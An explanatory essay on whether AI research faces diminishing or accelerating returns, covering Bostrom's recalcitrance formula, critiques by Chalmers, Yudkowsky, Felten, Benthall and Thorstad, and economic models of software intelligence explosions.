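# Diminishing or Accelerating Returns to AI Research: Bostrom's View and the Evidence

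## What Bostrom says about returns to optimisation

Economists call what an extra unit of some input yields its "returns". Returns diminish when each further unit yields less than the one before, as when a farmer hires a twentieth worker for a field that ten could manage. In artificial intelligence (AI), the input is research effort and the yield is better AI systems. Unusually, the yield can add to the input, because AI systems now write code and analyse papers for the companies that build them. Whether progress speeds up or dwindles depends largely on how that added effort compares with the growing difficulty of the work.

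The philosopher Nick Bostrom put this contest at the centre of *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book he published while directing the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. The book asked how quickly machines might go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, and offered a simple formula for thinking about the question. Bostrom has since returned to the subject in interviews. In 2026 he seems to think that further effort could eventually produce smaller and smaller gains, but that progress so far suggests the opposite.

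Most current AI systems are neural networks, which contain a very large number of adjustable values called *parameters*. During *training*, a computer runs the network on examples or practice tasks and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters so that later answers score better. *Compute* is the amount of calculation training takes, usually counted in arithmetic operations, though people also use the word for the chips. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare systems.

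Better AI can come from more compute or from better methods. *Software efficiency* is how efficiently methods turn compute into capability, so a technique that reaches last year's benchmark score with half the compute doubles software efficiency. *Effective compute* is the amount of compute multiplied by software efficiency. A developer who uses ten times the training compute, with methods three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute.

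### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Optimising something means looking for changes that make it better by some standard and keeping the ones that work. An engineer who redesigns a network is optimising it, and so is the computer that trains it. Bostrom uses *optimisation power* to mean the total effort of this kind that goes into making a system more intelligent, adjusted for quality. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, a digest of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad, calls it "quality-weighted design effort". Ten brilliant researchers count for more than ten novices, and AI systems that do useful research also count.

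*Recalcitrance* is Bostrom's word for how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to the book's fourth chapter, sets out the relation between the two:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Suppose one point of intelligence, on some scale, requires two units of effort. A team that supplies ten units a year gains five points a year. If recalcitrance then doubles, so that a point takes four units, the team has to double its effort to keep the same pace. In these terms, returns diminish when recalcitrance rises as the system improves.

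The formula is close to a definition, because nobody can measure recalcitrance directly. An observer estimates effort and progress, then divides effort by progress to get recalcitrance. The formula yields a forecast only when combined with assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance will change, and nearly all the disagreements are about those assumptions.

Bostrom used the formula to think about the speed of a *takeoff*, the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The chapter argues for the faster speeds, and much of its argument concerns what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which the system supplies most of the effort that improves it.

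### Four ways a self-improving system can grow

A system's behaviour beyond the crossover follows from the formula dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is optimisation power and R is recalcitrance. If the system supplies all of its own optimisation power, in proportion to its intelligence, then O = cI, where c is a constant. How its intelligence grows then depends on how R changes.

If recalcitrance stays constant at k, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c/k)I. The growth rate is proportional to I, so I grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time.

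If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, R = kI, the two factors of I cancel and leave dI/dt = c/k. The smarter system applies more optimisation power, but the problem has become harder in the same proportion, so intelligence grows linearly, by the same amount every year.

If recalcitrance rises even faster, with the square of intelligence, then dI/dt = c/(kI). Each gain in intelligence slows the next, and I grows with the square root of time.

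Recalcitrance might also fall as intelligence rises. If R = k/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c/k)I², whose solution goes to infinity at a definite date (a finite-time blow-up). No physical machine could reach infinite intelligence, so the sensible reading is that growth becomes extremely fast until something outside the equation stops it.

The table works these cases through for a system that starts at I = 1, with c/k = 0.1 and time in years.

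| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after t years | Years from 1 to 2 | Years from 2 to 4 | Years from 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k/I (falling) | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| k (constant) | e^(0.1t) | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| kI (rising) | 1 + 0.1t | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| kI² (rising steeply) | √(1 + 0.2t) | 15 | 60 | 240 |

The four systems look fairly similar at the start. The first doubling takes five years in the quickest system and fifteen in the slowest, a gap that an observer with rough data might easily miss. By the third doubling, the quickest takes 1.25 years and the slowest takes 240. Early evidence about the pace of progress is therefore a weak guide to which curve the world is on, unless the measurements are good enough to show whether doubling times are getting shorter.

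The table leaves out an intermediate case, in which recalcitrance rises only with the square root of intelligence. The same starting values then give I = (1 + 0.05t)², so the system gains 1.25 points in its first decade, 1.75 in its second and 2.25 in its third. Each decade brings a larger gain even though the work keeps getting harder, but the doubling time grows from 8.3 years to 11.7. Whether this growth counts as "accelerating" therefore depends on whether it is measured in points or in doublings.

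Intelligence has no agreed unit, so whether its growth looks steady or accelerating depends on the scale. If a researcher replaces I with its logarithm, exponential growth becomes a straight line, although growth that reaches infinity in finite time still does so. It helps to ask instead when a system can first do a particular job, because that date is the same on any scale.

The assumption O = cI is just as open to question. It leaves out the human researchers, who supplied all the effort at the beginning. If they contribute a constant amount E, total effort is E + cI, and the crossover comes when cI equals E. With constant recalcitrance, growth changes gradually from roughly linear well before the crossover to roughly exponential well after it. The assumption also treats effort as proportional to intelligence. A system twice as capable might do far more than twice as much useful research,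 especially if its owners can run many copies of it, or less than twice as much if it has to wait for slow experiments.

### Where Bostrom expected improvement to be hard or easy

Bostrom thought that recalcitrance would differ greatly between routes to greater intelligence. Better diet and public health are among the less promising routes, and in *Superintelligence 6* he judges that they have "steeply diminishing returns". The large gains come from ending severe deficiencies, so a population that already eats well has little to gain from more spending on food.

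Bostrom singled out AI software as the route where recalcitrance might be very low. One of his reasons is that researchers could have everything in place except one insight. They would then make little progress for years, and a great deal at once when they found the missing insight.

Another reason concerns systems with more than one way of solving a problem. A program might have two components and always use whichever is better. The older component starts at 10 points and gains one a year, while the newer one starts at 2 and doubles every year. The program scores 10, 11 and 12 in the first three years, then 16 and 32 because the newer component has overtaken the older. Anyone watching only the overall score would have expected 13 and 14. Bostrom added that people may overlook progress among systems that all strike them as stupid, much as they may miss differences in ability between two animals.

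These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. The missing insight would be a real case of low recalcitrance, while the two-component program and the human blind spot show that observers could think recalcitrance was high when it was already low. Both are good reasons to distrust a reassuring trend, but they are not by themselves evidence that AI software is easy to improve.

Bostrom also pointed to sources of easy improvement that a new human-level system might be able to use. It could quickly read and learn from much of what humanity has written, and its owners could buy more hardware to run it on a larger scale. Both possibilities look weaker now than they did in 2014, because developers train language models on an enormous amount of public text long before the models reach human-level skill, and they already buy chips in vast quantities. Each source also provides only a one-off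 gain. Once a system has learned from the existing text, for example, further progress has to come from somewhere else.

So the case for a fast takeoff relies heavily on the numerator of the formula, optimisation power. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* describes Bostrom as claiming that a large amount of design effort will go into improving artificial systems. That is plausible, since success attracts money and talent, and a system past the crossover adds its own work. But we can't tell whether takeoff would be fast without also estimating how quickly recalcitrance rises relative to that effort. In the table above, effort grows in all four systems, yet two of them take longer to double each time.

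### Bostrom's statements in 2025 and 2026

*The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that Bostrom told The London Standard he was "quite impressed by the speed of developments" in AI over the past several years. He also thought the world was "on the track towards" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as intelligent as people. By Al-Sibai's account, he had been mostly speculating when he wrote the book in the early 2010s.

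In late May 2026, Bostrom also discussed returns to scaling, which means building larger models with more data and compute, in an interview with the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology that the news site 36Kr republished. He said it was unlikely but possible that these returns would start to diminish. He was presumably referring to what models can do rather than their measured error, because under the formulas known as scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute already reduces error by less than the one before.

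In the same interview he compared research feedback, in which better AI does more of the research that improves AI, to a critical mass in nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. In a small lump most of the neutrons escape, so each split causes fewer than one further split on average and the reaction dies away. Above the critical mass, each split causes more than one further split on average and the reaction grows.

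Research feedback can be described in the same terms. Suppose one improvement in AI makes possible extra research that yields 0.8 of another improvement of the same size. That leads to 0.64, then 0.51, and so on, until the total approaches five times the original gain. With 1.2 in place of 0.8, the total grows without limit. Near the threshold of 1, a modest change in how useful AI is to researchers can therefore turn a large but limited boost into a runaway process. Feedback that is weak today could become strong later, but a visible boost today does not show that the threshold is near.

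Bostrom described the present takeoff as medium speed, which on the 2014 scale means months or years. He may have been using "takeoff" more loosely than in the book, where it starts at human-level machine intelligence, because only eight months earlier he had said the world was still heading towards that level. A medium speed is also compatible with several patterns of recalcitrance. A system with constant recalcitrance and a doubling time of a few months would take years to improve a thousandfold, and so might a system with slowly rising recalcitrance and a great deal of effort applied to it.

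In *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), a 13 May episode of the podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI, the journalist Nicholas Thompson asks Bostrom whether recursive self-improvement has arrived, then turns to the physical limits of intelligence. Such limits imply that recalcitrance must eventually rise, however it changes before then. Shortform's *#2525* (2026) summarises Bostrom's 14 July appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, where they discussed AI's "rapidly accelerating development". That phrase is Shortform's, and it describes the pace of development, not the return on effort.

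The claim that Bostrom thinks current progress suggests accelerating returns is therefore an inference, based mainly on his calling diminishing returns to scaling unlikely and partly on his remarks about speed. The inference is reasonable, but it combines statements about different things. Someone can be impressed by how fast a field moves without having a view on how much progress the last unit of effort produced.

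### Three questions that the word "returns" runs together

Discussions of Bostrom's view go wrong most often by treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another:

- **Marginal returns:** does each further unit of effort buy less improvement than the one before?
- **Pace:** is progress speeding up over time?
- **Feedback:** does the extra research that better AI makes possible outrun the rising difficulty of the work?

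Bostrom's remark about scaling concerns marginal returns, his being impressed by recent developments concerns pace, and his comparison with a critical mass concerns feedback. These three questions can have different answers. For example, if a system's score equals the square root of all the research effort ever spent on it, and that total quadruples every year, the score doubles every year even though each additional unit of effort raises it by less than the one before.

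| Year | Total effort so far | Score | Points gained that year | Effort per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | | |
| 2 | 400 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 6,400 | 80 | 40 | 120 |

Marginal returns fall throughout. A point takes 30 units of effort in the second year and 120 in the fourth. Yet the pace rises from 10 points a year to 40, because the effort spent each year quadruples while the effort needed for each point only doubles. A critic who cites the last column and an enthusiast who cites the one beside it are therefore both using accurate figures.

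We can't tell from the pace of progress whether it will last. Developers put in 4,800 units of effort in the fourth year. If they put in another 4,800 in the fifth, instead of quadrupling the total, the score rises to about 106, a gain of 26 points compared with 40 the year before. Another year at the same level adds 21. The acceleration came entirely from growth in effort, and it ends as soon as that growth does. Human effort cannot keep quadrupling for long, because money and skilled people eventually run short.

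Research feedback could take over at that point if AI systems supplied the missing growth. Suppose that from the end of the fourth year they do all the research and supply 60 units of effort a year for each point of their score. At a score of 80, they supply 4,800 units a year, the same as before. The next point takes about twice the current score in units of effort, or 160, so they improve at 30 points a year. At a score of 160, they supply 9,600 units a year, but the next point takes 320, so the rate is still 30. This is the linear case from the earlier table, in which the systems keep improving themselves indefinitely at a constant rate.

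If the machines' effort instead grew with the square of their score, perhaps because better systems also took fewer resources to copy, the yearly gain would rise in proportion to the score and growth would be exponential. An observer could not tell from the first four years which case to expect. The record would be identical in both, because people did the research in those years and the two cases differ only in how much research a better system can do.

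*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, asks whether progress could accelerate rapidly through better software alone once AI has automated AI research. It concludes from empirical evidence that feedback loops "could overcome diminishing returns". On this view, marginal returns do diminish, and the outcome depends on how fast. Researchers express this rate as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if r is high enough and slows if it is low, so showing only that AI research is getting harder does not refute Bostrom's conclusion.

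## Arguments from philosophy and computer science

The argument over whether self-improving machines would keep improving began decades before anyone could measure the process. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, made the claim at least twice. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected people to put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, at which point an "explosion" would occur. Later writers usually quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which has three steps:

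1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.

Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The three steps support part of this. If people designed the machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design a successor better than itself. The successor can presumably do the same. But an endless series of improvements may still add up to very little. If one generation is 10% better than its designer, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and the gain keeps halving, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

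### The proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the premise that Good's argument lacks. His *proportionality thesis* is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If this holds, a system 10% more intelligent than its designer can build something at least 10% more intelligent than anything its designer could build. The gains would compound instead of shrinking, and after 49 generations the system would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original.

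The thesis only has to hold for one family of systems, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence. Chalmers describes superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take about four years at one a month, or about half a century at one a year. Chalmers expected the machines to run on hardware much faster than a brain, which would shorten each generation.

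Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he argued against them with an example. The difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seems small, he argued, yet it led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults with this example. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it is poor evidence about the fortieth generation of AI systems. It also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers.

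Both criticisms seem right. A single early success can't establish a claim about a long series, and Chalmers did not claim to have a proof. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he called the thesis "the key issue" and regretted that none of the 26 commentaries on his original article had focused on it. He also repeated a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A "superteacher" surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, superteachers would train still better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the pupils' brains have limits. Anyone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why AI design is different.

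Chalmers also had a fallback argument that does not depend on the proportionality thesis. Even if machines could not become much cleverer than people, they could become faster and more numerous. A system that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond us by any practical standard. Such speed and numbers would require a great deal of hardware, though, and would help only with work that does not have to wait for the outside world.

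### Returns on reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute framed the question as one about investment. An AI can use its thinking to improve its thinking, by finding better algorithms or obtaining more computing power. Yudkowsky called the additional thinking this produces the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and compared it to the multiplication factor k in a nuclear pile, as Bostrom would in 2026.

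If k is well below 1, the result is what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle. One argument for expecting a fizzle is that most search problems are exponentially large, so work w improves performance only by log(w). With logarithms to base 10, a million units of work produce a gain of 6 units. Reinvesting those 6 units brings the total work to 1,000,006 and the gain to about 6.000003, so further rounds of reinvestment add practically nothing.

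If k is only slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, somewhat as earlier technologies have, but k far above 1 combined with quick reinvestment leads to an intelligence explosion.

The delay before reinvestment matters as much as k. In the first nuclear pile, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the same k had applied to the prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, an AI that improves by rewriting its software may improve much faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory, even if each round of improvement is equally productive.

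Yudkowsky thought a high k was likely. The human mind seemed to him poorly designed for modern intellectual work (most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads), so there should be plenty of room for improvement. He also saw no reason why improvement should suddenly become difficult just past the human level. These are reasons to expect that better minds are possible, but they are weaker evidence about how much effort each improvement would take. For that, he turned to evolution, the one process known to have produced human intelligence.

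### What human evolution can show

Yudkowsky saw no sign in human evolution that intelligence becomes exponentially harder to improve. If it did, natural selection should have needed far longer for each successive advance. On the dates he uses, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, but about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the advance did not take exponentially larger brains either.

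The growth of the brain is a further clue. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let an animal do the same thinking on 19%, and additional thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go elsewhere, such as to the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better "algorithms" must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, at least for a while.

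However, selection for intelligence may also have intensified as competition between early humans came to depend more on cleverness, and this could have hidden falling returns. Yudkowsky answered with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.03% advantage, the chance is 0.06% and the time is about 87,500 generations. At twenty years a generation, that is about as long as the interval from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If the benefit of each mutation had fallen that far, very little evolution would have happened.

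The calculation gives a lower bound on gains in fitness, not intelligence. If people strongly preferred clever mates, for instance, a tiny cognitive advantage could have greatly increased reproductive success. Yudkowsky accepted that this would weaken the inference. He also acknowledged that returns on larger brains may have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than ours.

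A different worry is that much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from gains that can happen only once, such as language and writing, which let people build on what others have learned. Yudkowsky agreed that such gains exist, but doubted that all the important ones had already happened. People can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another or edit their own neural circuitry, but an AI might be able to do both.

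There is also a selection effect, because intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, even if it almost never does. Yudkowsky, following work by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, argues that this bias mostly concerns the stages before there were animals as clever as mice. An improbable step would probably have taken up a large part of the Earth's history, but the interval between our ape-like ancestors and ourselves was short.

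Even if all these replies succeed, the evidence is about blind selection. Engineers can plan, so Yudkowsky expected them to find each step easier than evolution did. But the difficulty could still rise faster from one step to the next for engineers than it did for evolution. They might reach the level of *Homo erectus* in 80 years and then need another 90 to reach ours. Yudkowsky considered this possibility and thought it very unlikely. The evolutionary record is decent evidence that intelligence did not become exponentially harder to improve on the way to the human level. It isn't enough to calculate a value for k, and it doesn't show how hard intelligence is to improve beyond that level.

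### Logarithmic returns and the chess record

In a January 2018 post on the Princeton CITP blog, the computer scientist Ed Felten proposed computer chess as a different precedent. Chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, had risen nearly linearly for more than thirty years, even though computing power and the performance of the algorithms had both grown exponentially.

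Designing machines might be like this too. If the rate at which intelligence I improves is proportional to log(I), then

dI/dt = c log(I),

and after a long time T, intelligence grows roughly as T log T. The logarithm is what holds growth back. When I rises from a thousand to a million, log(I) only doubles, so a system a thousand times as intelligent improves just twice as fast. Between T = 100 and T = 200, T log T increases by a factor of 2.3, where a straight line would give 2. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance is rising almost in proportion to intelligence.

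Felten found this assumption very plausible but wrote that "we can't know for sure", and put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. Thorstad reports the same pattern elsewhere. In a survey by Thompson and colleagues, exponential growth in computing power produced at best linear gains in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, as well as chess.

Part of the pattern comes from the choice of scale. A player with a 100-point Elo lead should win 64% of the time, or odds of 16 to 9. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same amount, so a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains Elo points at a steady rate therefore has exponentially growing odds against a fixed opponent. Chalmers had conceded that his own argument also depends on the scale, so the important question is how much better the next design is.

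Chess is less discouraging on that question than the Elo graph suggests. Felten counted better algorithms as an input, but a machine that designs machines would produce them as an output. Yudkowsky compared IBM's Deep Blue with a later program, Deep Rybka 3. Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, while Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, making it about 500 points stronger with a fifth of the computing power. He added that the enthusiasts who wrote chess programs put in little effort compared with what Intel spent on chips. Software design in chess seems to have yielded rapid gains, even though each improvement in software added only a limited number of Elo points.

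This reply removes the support that chess seemed to give Felten's equation, but it doesn't refute the equation. People wrote those programs, so the record cannot show how much more a more intelligent designer would have achieved. Developers can study this empirically now that AI systems do design work.

### Data, hardware and other bottlenecks

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tried to say why recalcitrance would rise, by looking at one ability that any intelligent system needs. The ability is prediction, and Benthall models it with Bayes' rule. The predictor starts with a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and updates those probabilities as data arrive. There are four ways to do this better:

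| Way to improve | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Compute the update more accurately | A perfect calculation cannot be improved |
| Compute it faster | The speed of the hardware |
| Start from a better prior | Without data, the system has no basis for choosing one |
| Collect better data | No fixed limit, but the system has to interact with the world |

A system that can change only its own code will eventually exhaust the gains from doing so. To improve further, it needs hardware or data from outside, and these may become harder to get as it improves. If recalcitrance then rises in proportion to intelligence, the growth of intelligence settles at a constant amount per year. Benthall did not consider the argument decisive, but concluded that rules on data and hardware probably matter more than the work of algorithm designers.

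The argument's obvious weakness is that it assumes an isolated system. Yudkowsky had already criticised a similar proof that self-improvement must be slow, which relied on defining self-improvement as something a program does alone. A real AI could rent servers, run experiments or earn money to buy more of both. The ceilings in the table may also be far away. For example, a problem with 100 yes-or-no unknowns has about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need some 40,000 years to carry out the exact update. Practical systems therefore have to approximate, and a better approximation can substitute for an enormous amount of hardware.

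If Benthall is right, progress should come mainly from chips and data, and better algorithms should contribute less and less when both are held fixed.

Thorstad makes a broader argument from bottlenecks. If a tenth of the time a process takes cannot be reduced, speeding up the rest can make the whole process at most ten times faster. An AI that writes code instantly still has to wait for its experiments to run, and for someone to build factories and power stations. This limit holds for a fixed process, but researchers can often reorganise the work so that it depends less on the slow step, and Yudkowsky expected an intelligent system to look for ways around whatever held it back. How far it could get depends on how well inputs can substitute for each other, especially research labour and computing power. Even a tenfold speed-up would be significant, since it would fit a decade of research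 into a year.

Physical limits would eventually end any intelligence explosion. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and pushing more energy through a circuit makes it overheat. But there is little reason to think that the human brain is near the limit for thinking machines, so an explosion could end well above human intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He concludes that thinking could in principle run at least a million times faster.

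### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad's most important objection is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so each later one takes more work. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Having machines do the research does not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems that remain.

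This bears on Chalmers's thesis, which requires each generation of AI to make at least as large a proportional gain as the one before. It also undermines one of Bostrom's historical arguments. According to Thorstad, Bostrom imagined that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months, roughly in line with Moore's law and better software, under roughly constant effort. That would mean recalcitrance had been falling. But chipmakers kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research, because research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom's assumption of constant effort was therefore wrong, and the case for falling recalcitrance loses its main historical support.

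The same figures can also be used against Thorstad. An eighteenfold increase in effort is a little over four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it would have doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. Each unit of effort produced a smaller percentage gain, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of output. Yudkowsky had already argued, without these numbers, that Moore's law reflects how fast human engineers progressed as the problems got harder, and that there is no reason to expect the same pace from engineers who themselves speed up with every new chip.

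Thorstad replies that the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet it would be odd to claim that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If 21 doublings of hardware amount to only a few doublings of research ability, the loop may still die out. So the dispute again depends on how much additional research better AI can do, which figures for falling research productivity do not measure.

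Thorstad argues only against the hypothesis that growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He allows that falling productivity may not seriously threaten "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and that some models of explosive growth already include this decline. A burst of rapid progress that carried AI well past human researchers and then slowed down would be consistent with nearly everything in the paper, and would still matter a great deal to people living through it.

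The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad holds that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and Felten argues similarly. Yudkowsky would reply that a sudden rise in difficulty just as machines take over the research is also a specific claim, and nobody has observed such a rise. This disagreement tends to matter less once there are measurements.

### Which premises can be tested

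Intelligence is hard to measure, but Chalmers showed that the argument doesn't depend on measuring it. The argument works for any capacity if gains in it bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to create systems that have it. His example is programming ability. An explosion in programming ability would matter if it brought other abilities with it, such as skill at science, and whether it does can be checked separately.

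| Premise | Argued by | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Better designers build proportionately better successors | Chalmers | How much each AI model improves the next one, compared with what its predecessor contributed |
| Reinvested gains more than pay for themselves | Yudkowsky | Doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of research effort, and how much research the better software can do |
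| Design ability grows only with the logarithm of intelligence | Felten | Research done by stronger and weaker models given the same time and computing power |
| Data and hardware set the pace | Benthall | Progress when developers hold both fixed |
| Ideas get harder to find faster than AI can compensate | Thorstad | Long records of research effort and results, set against the growth in AI's own contribution |

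All of these tests cover only part of a curve. Thorstad made that complaint about Turing, and it applies equally to the evidence from chess ratings, drug approvals and the history of chips, nearly all of which comes from human researchers working at human speed.

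## Models in which AI does the research

Most recent models of research feedback start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Applied to AI, it gives the growth rate of software efficiency, A:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant that sets the overall speed. If the growth rate is 0.5, A is growing at 50% a year.

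The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. But researchers working in parallel often pursue the same ideas or wait for each other's results, so λ is usually below 1. At λ = 0.6, doubling the staff speeds up progress by only about 52%.

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate a given staff can achieve by about 29%, and at β = 1 it halves it. Whenever β is above zero, a staff of fixed size makes ever smaller percentage gains.

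Steady growth therefore requires more and more researchers. The growth rate of A stays constant only if the rise in L^λ cancels the fall in A^(−β), which happens when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. A then grows λ/β times as fast as L. This ratio is r. If r is 2 and the workforce doubles every two years, software efficiency doubles every year. When the workforce grows steadily, cumulative research effort grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. Researchers can estimate r from records of human work without knowing λ and β separately.

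### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L, and folding the constant of proportionality into k, gives

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If the two are equal, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises. Since r = λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1.

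In the simplest case, λ = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much research as the one before, and twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. At r = 2, β is 0.5, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research and about 0.71 times as long as the one before. At r = 0.5, β is 2, so each doubling takes four times as much research and twice as long. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take 12 months.

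| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months taken by the first five doublings | Months until A has doubled ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 40 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 12,276 |

At r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, at which point A becomes infinite in the model. At r = 0.5, A never stops growing, but ten doublings take more than a thousand years.

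Research gets harder in every row, even the one that ends in an explosion, in the sense that each doubling takes more effort than the last. Bostrom's recalcitrance instead measures the effort needed for each additional point. With λ = 1, recalcitrance in his sense falls when r is above 1 (as in the r = 2 row), stays constant when r = 1, and rises when r is below 1 (as in the r = 0.5 row).

A lower λ makes any change of pace more gradual. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. If r is still 2 but λ is 0.3, each doubling takes 0.90 times as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after about ten years instead of 41 months.

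The constant k has no effect on the threshold. A company with better tools might finish every doubling in half the time, but whether its growth sped up or slowed down would still depend on r. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, based on the ratio of the strength of research feedback to the rate at which progress gets harder. As in Bostrom's comparison with a critical mass, feedback amplifies itself when this ratio is above 1. Rapid progress is therefore not necessarily self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate.

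The step from A to L is also somewhat doubtful, because it treats a better AI as equivalent to more copies of the old one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that such a model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research that makes them more intelligent, and would presumably choose the better mix of gains in labour and intelligence.

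### Why no real system reaches infinity

At r = 2, the 21st doubling in the example would take less than nine hours and the 41st about thirty seconds. No developer could design, train and test a new system in thirty seconds. Software efficiency must also have a ceiling, because no program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a leading scientist.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. People who use these equations expect them to fit for a while and then fail, just as exponential growth describes bacteria well until they run short of food. How much AI improves before then depends on where the limits are, which the equations don't specify.

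### Simulating full automation

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden added a ceiling to the model in a later report for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the moment when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They hold computing power fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from software.

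The simulation itself takes only a few lines of code. Software has recently doubled every three months in their units, which count any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as twice the number of AI researchers would. Full automation divides that time by an initial speed-up. After each doubling, the program works out the length of the next one from the formula above and reduces r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden ran it with many random combinations of these inputs:

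| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r immediately after automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
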